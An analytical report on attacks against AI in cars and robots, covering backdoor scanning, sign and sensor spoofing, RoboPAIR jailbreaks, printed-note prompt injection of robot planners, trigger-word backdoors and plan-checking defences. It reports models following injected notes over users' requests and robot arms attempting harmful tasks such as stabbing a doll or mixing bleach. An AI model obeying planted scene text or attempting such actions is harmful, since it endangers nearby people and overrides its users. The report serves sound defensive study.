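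This evidence doesn't show that CW-Net prevents crashes. The team tested one type of planning model in a limited number of situations, and drivers needed time to interpret the percentages. The display can also show that a car stopped because the model matched the scene to a stopped vehicle, without showing why it matched.

CW-Net's developers studied ordinary failures, not attacks. If an attacker hid a pedestrian from the perception software, the planning model would receive a false description of the road, and CW-Net's ratings would reflect it. A driver might notice that a rating was missing, as happened with the cyclist, but noticing it then took repeated runs in which the backup worked, and a driver facing a real attack might get only one chance.

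Wrong explanations can also cause harm by themselves. *What did my car say?* (2025), a simulated driving study with 232 people, found that errors in a car's explanations lowered people's confidence in its driving, even though the driving itself was unchanged. An attacker who could alter only the explanations might therefore persuade a driver to take over from a car that was driving well.

### Scanning for backdoors

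The theorem on undetectable backdoors rules out a scanner that finds every backdoor, but many attackers will use less sophisticated methods. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for language models, built at Microsoft, that works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorize unusual training examples. It first prompts the model to reproduce parts of its training data, which may include poisoned examples. It then cuts the recovered text into possible triggers and tries each one. A real trigger tends to make the model's output unusually predictable and to change how the model distributes its attention across its input.

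The team tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It identified 36 of 41 models (about 88 per cent) whose backdoor produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered working triggers from most of a smaller group of models whose backdoor made them write insecure code.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all thirteen about 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, a company that screened 1,000 clean models could face about 200 false alarms, and an engineer would have to investigate each one.

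If instead false alarms are negligible and one model in 100 contains a backdoor like those in the test, a clean scan lowers the chance that a particular model has one from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800. That reduction is worthwhile for an inexpensive check on a downloaded model.

The calculation does not apply to other kinds of backdoor. The scanner works best when the trigger is a fixed word or phrase and the response is always the same. Backdoors are harder to find when the trigger depends on the meaning of a conversation or the response varies. The scanner also needs the model's files, so an operator cannot use it on a closed model. Microsoft's tests did not cover models that read camera images, where the trigger might be an object on a warehouse shelf. A supplier who edits the weights directly may leave no poisoned examples for the scanner to recover.

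### What a clean result means

Suppose the forklift's model detects the worker in all of 3,000 test images chosen at random from a normal working week. The tester can be 95 per cent confident that the model misses the worker in fewer than 1 in 1,000 images of that kind. This is useful for assessing the risk of accidents, but an attacker does not choose images at random, and could use one that reliably hides the worker but that the tester would never draw.

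Attack testing comes closer to the right question, but a clean result is also limited evidence of security. Nasr and colleagues write that such a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A test report should therefore state what access the attackers had, how long they tried, whether they knew the design, and whether success meant a wrong output or a dangerous movement. Without those details, an operator cannot tell whether the model passed because it was strong or because the test was easy.

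Clean results also expire when the developer retrains the model. Engineers must even recalculate a smoothing guarantee, because the voting shares will have changed.

The KataGo and language-model results support the view that developers cannot expect to find every weakness before attackers do. They do not show that attackers will find the rest, or that a weakness in a model will cause a machine to move. They still give an engineer approving a robot a strong reason to require a separate way of stopping it, even when testing finds no weaknesses.

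### Does understanding a model also help attackers?

Attackers can use many of the same discoveries as defenders. Attacks on the MELON defence succeeded 76 per cent of the time, rising to 95 per cent when the attacker knew how it worked. Once researchers understood how their program beat the Go program KataGo, a person could use the same method without the program's help. A dishonest supplier can run Microsoft's scanner on a backdoored model and keep adjusting the backdoor until the scanner no longer detects it.

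But keeping a defence's design secret is a poor substitute for fixing its weaknesses. An attack developed without any knowledge of MELON's design still succeeded three times in four. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers full details of a defence, because testers without them may miss weaknesses that a better-informed attacker would find. They also published their methods, arguing that developers would otherwise keep relying on defences that do not work.

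Understanding a weakness helps defenders most when it shows them something they can fix. Motional's engineers can give a planning model the information about cyclists that it lacks, and an attacker then gains little from knowing about the old fault. KataGo's developers also understood their program's weakness, but new attackers kept finding versions of it that the retrained program could not handle.

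A developer can limit this risk by showing detailed explanations only to engineers and safety drivers. A passenger who could watch CW-Net's ratings might learn which roadside objects make the car register a stopped vehicle, and then use one to make other cars brake.

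## Do attacks that work in the laboratory work on road vehicles?

Researchers who attack a car's AI can measure whether the model gave a wrong output, whether the vehicle then behaved wrongly (for example, by braking for no reason or leaving its lane), and whether it crashed. Most published success rates cover only the model's output.

### The stop sign and the Tesla

In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier identified it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. The classifier made this mistake in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames from a moving car. But the car only carried the camera, so the test measured only the classifier's output. The classifier was also a research model whose weights the team had.

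In 2019, researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab put small stickers on the road surface, and a Tesla that was steering itself mistook them for a lane marking and moved towards the oncoming lane. The car was a model on sale to the public, although the test was controlled. Tesla replied that a driver could override the system at any time with the steering wheel or the brakes. That defence depends on an attentive driver, which a robotaxi does not have. Tesla has since changed its cars' computers and software, so the test is weak evidence about current models.

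Later researchers moved from attacking classifiers, which name a sign in a picture that shows little else, to attacking detectors, which must first find the sign in a street scene. They seldom tested their attacks on cars that people can buy. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six earlier studies that hid or faked signs in the physical world. Only two had tested such a car, and each tested only one car model.

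### Four cars on a rooftop

Wang's team borrowed or rented four cars and drove them towards altered signs on the roof of a parking structure. It tested four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. The team agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four or how each one performed.

The cars' sign-recognition systems were closed, so the researchers designed their stickers using two publicly available detectors and relied on the attacks to transfer to the cars. They chose three published attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests. Each attack was meant to make the car miss a stop sign or a 25-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. Not every car could read both signs, which left five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two detectors, that made 30 combinations, and the researchers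 tried each one three times.

| Car | Sign | Combinations that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 |

The two successful combinations worked in all three runs. The other 28 never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.7 per cent. The original studies had reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent for the same attacks transferred to other research models.

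Those earlier figures were also a poor guide to which attack would work. One of the two successful combinations used the attack with the lowest original transfer rate, 18.9 per cent. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on all four cars, even though its inventors had made it work on a commercial vehicle.

An attack counted as successful if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed it. This tests more than a single model, because the display depends on the car's whole sign-recognition system. But a person drove throughout, so the test did not establish whether any of the cars, driving itself, would have gone through a stop sign.

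An attacker with a particular target can rent the same model, try different stickers on private land and keep one that works, so the 6.7 per cent figure does not measure a real attacker's chance of success. Wang's team took a little over two hours to test each car. An attacker trying the same six combinations would have found one that worked for Car 2's stop sign by the fifth try at the latest, but none that worked on the other cars.

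Three runs are also very few. At 95 per cent confidence, three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37 per cent, and three failures with a rate as high as 63 per cent. The team argues that more runs would probably give the same results, because a car has several chances to detect the sign on each approach. That is reasonable for the conditions they tested, sunny afternoons at five miles an hour, but dusk, rain or ordinary traffic might give different results. The team also did not test attacks that, like Eykholt's original stickers, make a system mistake one sign for another.

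### Cars that remember signs

One possible reason for the low success rate is that most of the cars kept signs in memory after they disappeared from view. Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign in every run. Ordinary tracking software typically keeps an object in memory for no more than three seconds. A longer memory is useful because a stop sign still applies after a lorry has blocked the camera's view of it.

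To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to prevent every detection that could put the sign into memory. To fake one, the attacker needs only a single false detection that the car remembers. Suppose that the camera takes 30 frames as the car approaches, which is 1.5 seconds of video at 20 frames a second. Suppose also that one detection is enough for the car to remember a sign, and that the result in each frame is independent of the others. If a hiding attack succeeds in a share p of frames and a faking attack in a share q, then:

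chance of hiding the sign = p³⁰

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − q)³⁰

A hiding attack that works in 95 per cent of frames hides the sign for the whole 30-frame approach only 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent, of the time. Even at 99 per cent of frames, it succeeds 74 per cent of the time. A faking attack that works in 5 per cent of frames succeeds about 79 per cent of the time.

Each real frame looks much like the one before, so the results are not independent. If all 30 frames always gave the same result, the hiding attack would succeed 95 per cent of the time and the faking attack 5 per cent. The true figures probably lie between these and the figures for independent frames.

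A car may also need more than one frame to remember a sign. Wang's team allow for this by dividing the approach into stretches, each just long enough for the car to form a memory:

number of stretches = d ÷ (v × t)

Here d is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time the car needs to store the sign in memory. If t is half a second, the 1.5-second approach contains three such periods. If an attack has the same chance of success in each period as it had in each frame above, hiding a sign succeeds 0.95³, or 86 per cent, of the time and faking one succeeds 14 per cent of the time. The result therefore depends heavily on t. The cars needed no more than a second, but the team could not measure the exact time.

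The formula also suggests that the slow rooftop test made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. Over the same distance, a car travelling at 25 miles an hour has a fifth as many chances to store a sign in memory as one travelling at 5. This is a prediction, because Wang's team did not test the cars at higher speeds.

Wang's team used the formula to reassess the older attacks, with new outdoor measurements on research models. With access to the model's weights, the three hiding attacks succeeded in 57, 87 and 48 per cent of frames on average. Once the team allowed for memory, the calculated success rates fell to 7, 45 and 5 per cent. A faking attack from one of the same studies reached 88 per cent with the weights and 64 per cent without them. All these figures are calculations for research models, not results from commercial cars. The team tried only hiding attacks on commercial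 cars.

Sign memory explains at most some of the failures on the roof. All six combinations failed against Car 1, even though it did not remember signs in the memory test. The only car that any attack defeated was Car 2, which did remember them. The commercial models may differ too much from the public detectors for most attacks to transfer. Wang's team describe memory as a possible major factor and say they do not know why Car 2's stop-sign recognition was so vulnerable.

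### False readings from laser scanners

Many self-driving cars also measure distance directly with a laser scanner, or lidar, which sends out pulses of light and times their echoes. An echo from an object 30 metres away returns after about 200 nanoseconds. If an attacker's pulse reaches the scanner after 100 nanoseconds, the scanner can record a point 15 metres away where there is nothing. Enough false points together can look like an obstacle.

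*Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) explains that the attacker needs a light sensor, a signal generator and a laser that matches the scanner's, and must know the timing of the scanner's pulses. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes an attack that instead removes a real obstacle's points from the scan. The researchers showed in small-scale tests that they could track a moving scanner, but they found it harder to synchronize with a more distant scanner and to aim at a faster one.

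Radio interference requires less precise aim. In *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), researchers put a signal generator, an amplifier and an antenna in one car to interfere with the laser scanner on another. Within four metres, the attack hid the attacking car from the other car's detection model more than 80 per cent of the time. For safety, the target car moved at less than 10 kilometres an hour. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers four metres in under a third of a second, so an attacker staying that close would also risk a crash.

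A mirror can mislead a laser scanner without any electronics. It can deflect pulses aside, so that the scanner misses an obstacle, or bounce them off an object elsewhere, so that the scanner detects an obstacle in empty space. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested this on a real vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The abstract of a later version, in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), reports that a 0.18-square-metre mirror costing less than $60 could cause false detections and unsafe driving.

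The mirror attacks led to emergency braking, which is wrong vehicle behaviour and not just a wrong reading. The abstract also mentions "cascade collisions", but it is not good evidence of a physical crash because it does not separate the results on the vehicle from those in the team's driving simulator.

Mirrors also complicate the case for independent limits, because a well-placed one might mislead a separate laser scanner like the invented forklift's.

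### Stripes and stereo cameras

A stereo camera estimates distance from two pictures taken side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. Nearby points shift more than distant ones:

distance = focal length × spacing between the cameras ÷ shift

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, a shift of 15 pixels means the object is 20 metres away. But if the object has stripes that repeat every five pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour. It then measures a shift of 20 pixels and puts the object at 15 metres, or measures 10 pixels and puts it at 30.

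The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test of this weakness. Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and a self-driving vehicle's perception system then judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking, but the university does not report that the self-driving vehicle actually braked.

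The team found the same weakness in several sensors, traditional algorithms and AI models, so, like the weakness of linear models, it does not depend on opacity. Ordinary fences can cause the error without an attacker. Because the team understood the cause, they could change the traditional software to recognize repeated patterns and reject the wrong match. They also modified the AI models, but the account includes no success rates for either defence.

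*DepthVanish* (Xing, 2025) reports that repeated textures that worked well in digital images did poorly as physical patches until the researchers added regular gaps between them. It also reports that the improved patches worked on a commercial depth camera. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) made stereo models misjudge distance with a pattern that could also blend an object into its surroundings. Both studies measured errors in estimated distance, not the movement of a car.

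### Material placed over the sensors

An attacker with physical access to a car can tamper with its sensors instead of altering the road. In a study also on the VehicleSec '26 programme, Marco Calipari and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich covered cameras and laser scanners with a transparent film that bends light by a fixed angle. They tested the film in simulation, in the laboratory and on a self-driving research vehicle.

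The film can make a car or a pedestrian appear in the wrong place without necessarily making the model less confident in what it detects. If a film turns the whole view by 20 degrees, an object 20 metres straight ahead appears nearly seven metres to one side, almost two lane widths. In Calipari's tests, shifts of that angle had little effect on the detectors' confidence but seriously disrupted lane detection and the vehicle's estimate of its own movement.

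The abstract says these errors could make a vehicle enter the opposite lane, but does not report that the research vehicle did so. The researchers propose looking for optical traces of the film and for scenes that do not make sense. Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker has to touch the sensors but can reach them from outside the car. Fleet staff could inspect the sensors before each shift, whereas private owners may rarely check them.

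Damage to a lens can have a similar effect. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) corrupted a commercial stereo camera's distance estimates by degrading the view through one of its two lenses.

The main attacks on distance sensing and sensor views need different equipment and access, and few have produced a documented change in a vehicle's movement:

| Attack | Equipment | Access | Did a whole vehicle misbehave? |
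|---|---|---|---|
| False laser pulses | Light sensor, signal generator, matching laser | Clear line to the scanner and knowledge of its timing | Not established by the work above |
| Radio interference | Signal generator, amplifier, antenna | Within 4 m in the moving test | Not reported; the detector missed a car |
| Mirrors | Flat mirror | A place near the road | Yes, emergency braking |
| Repeating pattern | Projector | View of the target surface | Not reported; distance error large enough to trigger braking |
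| Light-bending film | Optical film | Contact with the sensor | Not reported; lane detection and position estimates failed |

### Does a second kind of sensor help?

A car that compares data from a camera and a laser scanner can reject an obstacle that only one of them detects. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that attacks on the camera alone had limited effect on vehicles with several kinds of sensor, so it concentrated on the laser scanner, where a successful attack could matter more.

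But an attacker can try to mislead both sensors in the same way. Duke University's *WARNING* describes research in which false laser points matched the direction of an object the camera could see. The two sensors agreed that something was there, but the distance was wrong. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed a 3D-printed object that neither sensor reliably detected. Simulated cars hit it in every trial. None of these attacks clearly went further than causing a simulated collision.

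*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, combined false infrared images with false laser readings in another simulation. It argues that attackers can exploit a car's reliance on agreement between its sensors.

Most tests of the complete path from sensor to steering are simulated because of cost and safety, according to a project in USENIX's *VehicleSec '25 Demo and Poster Session* (2025) that built a real test vehicle. A simulated collision cannot show how often an attack would work on the road, where lenses get dirty, light changes and other drivers react.

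### Has an attack on a car's AI caused a crash?

None of the work described here confirms a real crash or injury caused by an attack on a car's AI model or its sensors. Two keynote speakers at VehicleSec '26 made similar observations about attacks on cars in general. André Weimerskirch, an executive at an automotive security company, wrote that confirmed incidents "remain largely constrained to vehicle theft and chip tuning". Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, noted that researchers had repeatedly taken control of ordinary cars remotely but had found little evidence of similar attacks outside research.

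The lack of confirmed cases is fairly good evidence that such attacks are not both common and obvious. If someone put effective stickers on stop signs at busy intersections, many cars of the same model would fail at the same places, and investigators could find the stickers. The lack of cases also fits the finding that criminals prefer cheap, profitable methods, since making a stranger's car brake brings no obvious profit.

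But a single attack could easily look like an accident. The attacker might remove a sticker or switch off a projector before anyone investigates, and false laser pulses leave nothing on the road. Self-driving cars also make the same kinds of mistake without an attacker, as Motional's test car did in the CW-Net trials. Suppose investigators recognize one attack-caused crash in ten. After 20 such crashes, there would still be about a 12 per cent chance that they had recognized none.

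Manufacturers may also find problems that outsiders never learn about. heise's *Study* reports that University of Florida researchers warned makers of thermal cameras about a weakness but did not expect to hear whether the companies had fixed it. An operator who keeps only the model's list of detected objects may be unable to tell whether an attack or an ordinary error caused an unexplained stop or swerve. Also keeping the original camera images and laser readings gives investigators a better chance of finding a sticker, a pattern or a shifted view.

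## Do attacks on language-model robots produce dangerous movement?

An attacker who controls the model in a robot that takes spoken requests could cause more kinds of harm than one who shows a car a false road sign. The sign can make the car brake or fail to brake, while the robot can pick up a knife, pour a liquid or open a door. As with cars, though, many published tests check only the model's output and don't measure what a machine did.

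### From a request to a movement

In one common design, a language model writes a plan and separate control software carries it out. If a user asks the robot to serve an apple, the model might write these steps: find the apple, pick it up, put it on the cutting board, find the knife, grasp the knife, and cut the apple. The control software then calculates the joint movements for each step.

An attacker can attack this design through the user's request, anything the camera can see, the data used to adapt the model to the robot, or the connection to the server where the model runs. Changing one word of the plan can be enough to cause dangerous movement. If the last step names a hand instead of an apple, the control software will guide the knife to the hand just as accurately.

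Several times a second, a vision-language-action model takes the latest camera images and the request and outputs numbers that set how far the arm moves and turns and whether the gripper closes. Attackers can target it in much the same ways as a model that writes a plan, but a defender has no list of steps to inspect before the arm moves. *Annie* (2025) warns that such a model can turn small changes in its sensor data directly into unsafe movements.

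### Jailbreaks, from RoboPAIR onwards

In 2024 Alexander Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania presented RoboPAIR, an automated method for jailbreaking robots. One language model writes a request, the robot's model answers, and another model scores the answer so that the attacker can improve the next attempt. RoboPAIR also checks that the robot could execute the answer, because harmful text is useless to an attacker who needs valid robot commands.

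The team used RoboPAIR to attack three systems with different levels of access. They had full access to Dolphins, a self-driving model tested without a car on the road. They had partial access to the planner of a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot, and could only send requests to a Unitree Go2 robot dog. RoboPAIR reached a 100 per cent success rate on all three, meaning that the model gave a suitable response for every harmful task. Nobody was hurt in the tests.

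Later models resist the attack better, though unevenly. Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested RoboPAIR on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model for robots, in *RoboJailBench*. The attack succeeded 17 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the collection of images and tasks.

Vijay Kumar, one of RoboPAIR's creators, argues in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* that safeguards made for chatbots are not enough for robots. A chatbot can treat a request for bomb instructions as dangerous in any setting, but a robot has to judge whether an ordinary action is dangerous in its current surroundings.

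In 2025 Eliot Jones and colleagues, including Robey, adapted text attacks on chatbots to take control of robots run by vision-language-action models. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) describe this as "complete control authority" over the robot in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*. The attacker wants the robot to make a particular movement, which need not correspond to any request that sounds harmful, so a filter that looks for dangerous language could miss the attack.

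The result has practical limits. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) lists the attack among those that their inventors had not demonstrated on a real robot. It also notes that attackers often have to compute new text of this kind for each request.

### Signs that act as commands

An attacker who cannot speak to a robot or reach its network may still be able to attack it by putting a sign in front of it. Luis Burbano and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University developed a method for doing this, called CHAI.

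CHAI first uses a language model to search for the wording most likely to change the target model's decision. It then adjusts the sign's colour, lettering and position, because models often ignore a plain sign. Génération-NT's *Les voitures autonomes peuvent être piratées par de simples panneaux imprimés* gives success rates of 95.5 per cent for a drone tracking an object, 81.8 per cent for driving and 68.1 per cent for a drone's emergency landing.

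The driving figure comes from DriveLM, a model that produces text describing the scene and what the car should do. In The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, DriveLM chose to turn towards people crossing the road after reading the attacker's sign, though no car made the turn. The model could still recognize the pedestrians, so the sign corrupted its decision without hiding them.

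In the landing test, the drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. The attack's success rate rose from 68.1 to 92 per cent in a flight simulator, where each movement changed the next image. The drone evidently did not correct its mistake when it saw the crowded roof again as it flew.

The team also drove a camera-equipped, remote-controlled car through the corridors of a university building, where printed signs diverted it. DCOD's *Pirater une voiture autonome par injection de prompt visuel* (2026), a security blogger's account, reports a success rate above 87 per cent in tests on physical robots. This is good evidence that a sign can redirect a moving machine, but a small car in a corridor may lack the separate braking systems of a road vehicle.

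### Printed notes beside a robot arm

Samarakoon and colleagues studied plainer signs in August 2026. They put printed notes on a table with toy fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a robot arm, photographed the scene from above, and asked three models to plan how the arm should sort the food. They tried 20 attack notes and one harmless note, with three arrangements of the table and three versions of the request. They ran each combination ten times on each model, for a total of 5,670 trials.

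The arm never moved, and an attack counted as successful if the model's plan matched what the note's writer wanted, which usually meant putting an item in the wrong basket. This happened in 27.0 per cent of attack trials with GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent with Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note never produced such a plan.

Whether a note worked depended heavily on its wording. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes presented as coming from the system, an operator or a safety authority worked in 57 to 80 per cent of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the request. Notes that rewrote the sorting rule worked only when the user's request had spelled out a rule, so a more detailed request gave the attacker a rule to overwrite.

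In 99.9 per cent of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so the model had processed the note and followed it over the user's instructions. Samarakoon's team attribute Qwen's low rate to the model giving less attention to text in the scene, and suggest that a more conspicuous note might succeed.

The paper's counts do not fit that explanation well. Qwen explicitly rejected the note in 20.2 per cent of failed attacks, or about 345 trials, and obeyed it in about 90 others. So when Qwen mentioned a note, it rejected it about four times out of five, compared with about two in five for Gemini and one in four for GPT-4o. Qwen did often overlook the notes, but it also seems to have been better at refusing them.

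The team tested three defences against the same notes:

| Model | No defence | Model told to ignore text in the scene | Separate query checks the plan | Software masks all text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masking text in the robot's view stopped every attack in 5,400 trials, and a sorting robot that never needs to read should probably use it. But a robot that fetches medicine has to read the packet, and masking also prevents a robot from reading the word "bleach" on a bottle. The trials also used a fixed list of notes. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on language models give good reason to expect attacks to succeed more often once an attacker can adjust a note to the defence.

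A sign can also slow a robot down. Help Net Security's *An AI overthinking attack can tie a robot up* (2026) describes how researchers at Michigan Technological University combined puzzles and moral dilemmas on one sign to make the model reason at length before deciding. The largest slowdown was nearly sevenfold, on a model closely related to the one the researchers had used to design the signs. The danger depends on what the robot does while it waits. A vehicle that continues with its last command could hit something before the model answers, whereas an arm that holds still loses time.

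### A trigger word and a plastic hand

A backdoor gives the attacker more control over the plan. In MuTRAP, Al Nahian and colleagues at Binghamton University assumed that a robot maker uses an unmodified large language model on a central server. To adapt the model to a task such as kitchen work, the maker trains a soft prompt, a small set of numbers that the robot sends with each request. An attacker who supplies the training data for the soft prompt, or has access to the training, can plant a backdoor without tampering with the large model or the robot.

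The team tested this on seven language models, using two trigger words for each. When the request contained the trigger, the models produced every step of the harmful plan in 97.3 to 100 per cent of tests. Without it, they produced the correct, harmless response in at least 99.4 per cent of tests.

They also planted up to 20 triggers in one model. When they chose the trigger words by hand, the model began to treat other words as triggers too. With ten hand-picked triggers, an unrelated word set off the harmful plan up to 71.6 per cent of the time. The team's method of choosing triggers cut this to 2.5 per cent. They argue that using many triggers would also make the backdoor harder for scanners such as Microsoft's to find, but they did not test any scanners.

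The demonstration used a real arm on a wheeled base, with a toy knife and a plastic hand beside a cutting board. Popular Science reports that the robot put an apple on the board, picked up the knife and cut at the hand. This shows that a real arm can carry out the corrupted plan, but the success rates above are for written plans, not movements. For an attack to work, someone would also have to get the trigger word into a request once the robot was in use.

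### Checking the plan before the robot acts

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence, also built by the Binghamton group, in which a second language model reads the robot's plan and judges whether it is malicious. This is difficult because steps that are harmful in combination can look innocent by themselves. A robot might pour bleach into a cup, carry the cup to a table and later serve coffee in it, with dozens of unrelated steps in between.

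PROTEA first removes objects that the plan does not use, then examines one step at a time while keeping a record of what has changed. If an earlier step put bleach in a cup, the record should show this when the robot reaches for the cup to serve coffee. The team inserted harmful behaviour into household plans and tested PROTEA on them against a judge that reads the whole plan at once.

They measured precision, the share of flagged plans that really were malicious, and recall, the share of malicious plans that the judge flagged:

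| Judge model | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | Step by step: precision | Step by step: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 94% | 81% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 86% | 75% | 86% |
| Grok-3-mini | 93% | 96% | 69% | 95% |

Checking each step made these three judges worse. They flagged a robot for walking towards a bin, turning on a second light or throwing away clean towels. The method helped three weaker judges, two of which had caught only about half of the malicious plans when they read each plan as a whole. Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, told Popular Science that PROTEA was "reasonably accurate", which is fair if the operator chooses the method that suits the judge.

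Precision depends on the share of malicious plans in the test, so it does not measure how often a harmless plan sets off an alarm. If half the plans were malicious, GPT-4o-mini, reading whole plans, would have flagged about 10 per cent of the harmless ones, and Grok-3-mini, checking step by step, about 43 per cent. In a home where one plan in 1,000 is malicious, even the 10 per cent rate would produce more than 100 false alarms for each attack caught, and a family would soon turn the checker off.

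PROTEA also needs a judge that the attacker has not compromised and a correct description of the room. In the group's demonstration on a real robot, the arm carried out a malicious plan and threw away a box with medicine inside. This showed why a checker is needed, but not that PROTEA would have stopped the arm in time.

### Robots that attempt harmful tasks without an attack

An attack's success rate can be misleading if the robot would have done the harmful thing without the attack. In September 2026 Robocurve, a company that evaluates robots, let three models control a pair of real robot arms and asked them in plain words to do dangerous tasks. The tasks included putting a screwdriver in a toaster and pouring containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup.

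Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 requests to stab a baby doll. On the other four tasks, Claude and GPT-6 Astra together made 158 attempts in 160 trials. Across all five tasks, Astra completed 60 of its 97 attempts and Claude completed 34 of its 80. MolmoAct2, a model built for robots, never refused for safety reasons, but it lacked the skill to complete more than 6 of its 71 attempts.

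The test used one wording for each of five staged scenes, as Origo's *Nyugtalanító kísérlet* (2026) points out, so these rates are weak evidence of how robots behave in ordinary use. A broader study, *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap between words and actions in five Claude models across six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved safely in written versions but often failed when they controlled a simulated robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the rates do not estimate how often such failures would happen in a home.

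### What blurred images do to refusals

In November 2026 Robocurve tested what happens when someone also interferes with the robot's view. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each controlled two real arms using three low-resolution cameras. According to Arab 48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026), the five tasks were stabbing a baby doll, putting a power strip in water, pouring water into a toaster, mixing two dangerous chemicals and pouring a drink that was really bleach.

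Each model tried each task 12 times with the original images, 12 times with blurred ones and 12 times with images that the testers had altered to look harmless. In the altered images, the doll became an apple, the toaster became a pot and the chemicals had the labels of ordinary drinks. ASCII's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする* (2026) gives the results for all 900 trials:

| Images the model received | Dangerous attempts | Share |
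|---|---|---|
| Original | 81 of 300 | 27% |
| Blurred | 263 of 300 | 88% |
| Altered to look harmless | 291 of 300 | 97% |

Robocurve says in its announcement, which ASCII reproduces, that altered video misled every model it tested. All these figures count attempts, whether or not the arm completed the task.

The 97 per cent figure is the least surprising. A request to stab an apple is harmless, so a model that receives it with a picture of an apple should not refuse, and more safety training would not help. An attacker would have to control the path between the camera and the model, and someone would still have to make the dangerous request.

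The blurred images are more worrying because they contained no false objects. They only imitated a poor camera view, which steam or a greasy lens could cause without an attacker. The models evidently refused only when the danger was clearly visible, and otherwise went ahead. A safer robot would stop and ask for a better view when it could not identify what was in front of it. Developers could test for this by measuring how often a model asks for help as its images get worse.

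The effective sample is smaller than 900 because each type of image was tested on only 25 pairings of model and task, and the 12 repeats within a pairing probably gave similar results. The rise from 27 to 88 per cent is too large to dismiss for that reason, but other tasks could give quite different rates.

### What the defences cost

A fair test has to include ordinary requests, because a robot that refuses everything is safe but useless. In RoboJailBench, Yeke and colleagues paired a harmful and a harmless request with each of 590 images. In one pair, the harmful request is to smash a water bottle and the harmless one is to put it in a drawer. Besides RoboPAIR, they tested three attacks from an earlier project, BadRobot. The most successful was conceptual deception, which describes a harmful action in terms that sound harmless.

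They compared two defences on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. One adds a safety instruction written by Google researchers to the model's input. The other, RoboGuard, uses a separate language model to turn general safety rules into formal conditions for the room, and then checks the robot's plan against them. Simple averages of the results for the six image collections give:

| | No defence | Safety instruction | RoboGuard |
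|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual deception succeeds | 76% | 72% | 76% |
| RoboPAIR succeeds | 57% | 54% | 36% |
| Other two BadRobot attacks succeed | 15% | 5% | 14% |
| Model accepts ordinary tasks | 94% | 98% | 100% |

Neither defence did much against conceptual deception. RoboGuard worked better than the safety instruction against RoboPAIR, but worse against the weaker attacks. On driving images, RoboPAIR succeeded more often with the safety instruction (82 per cent) than without it (70 per cent).

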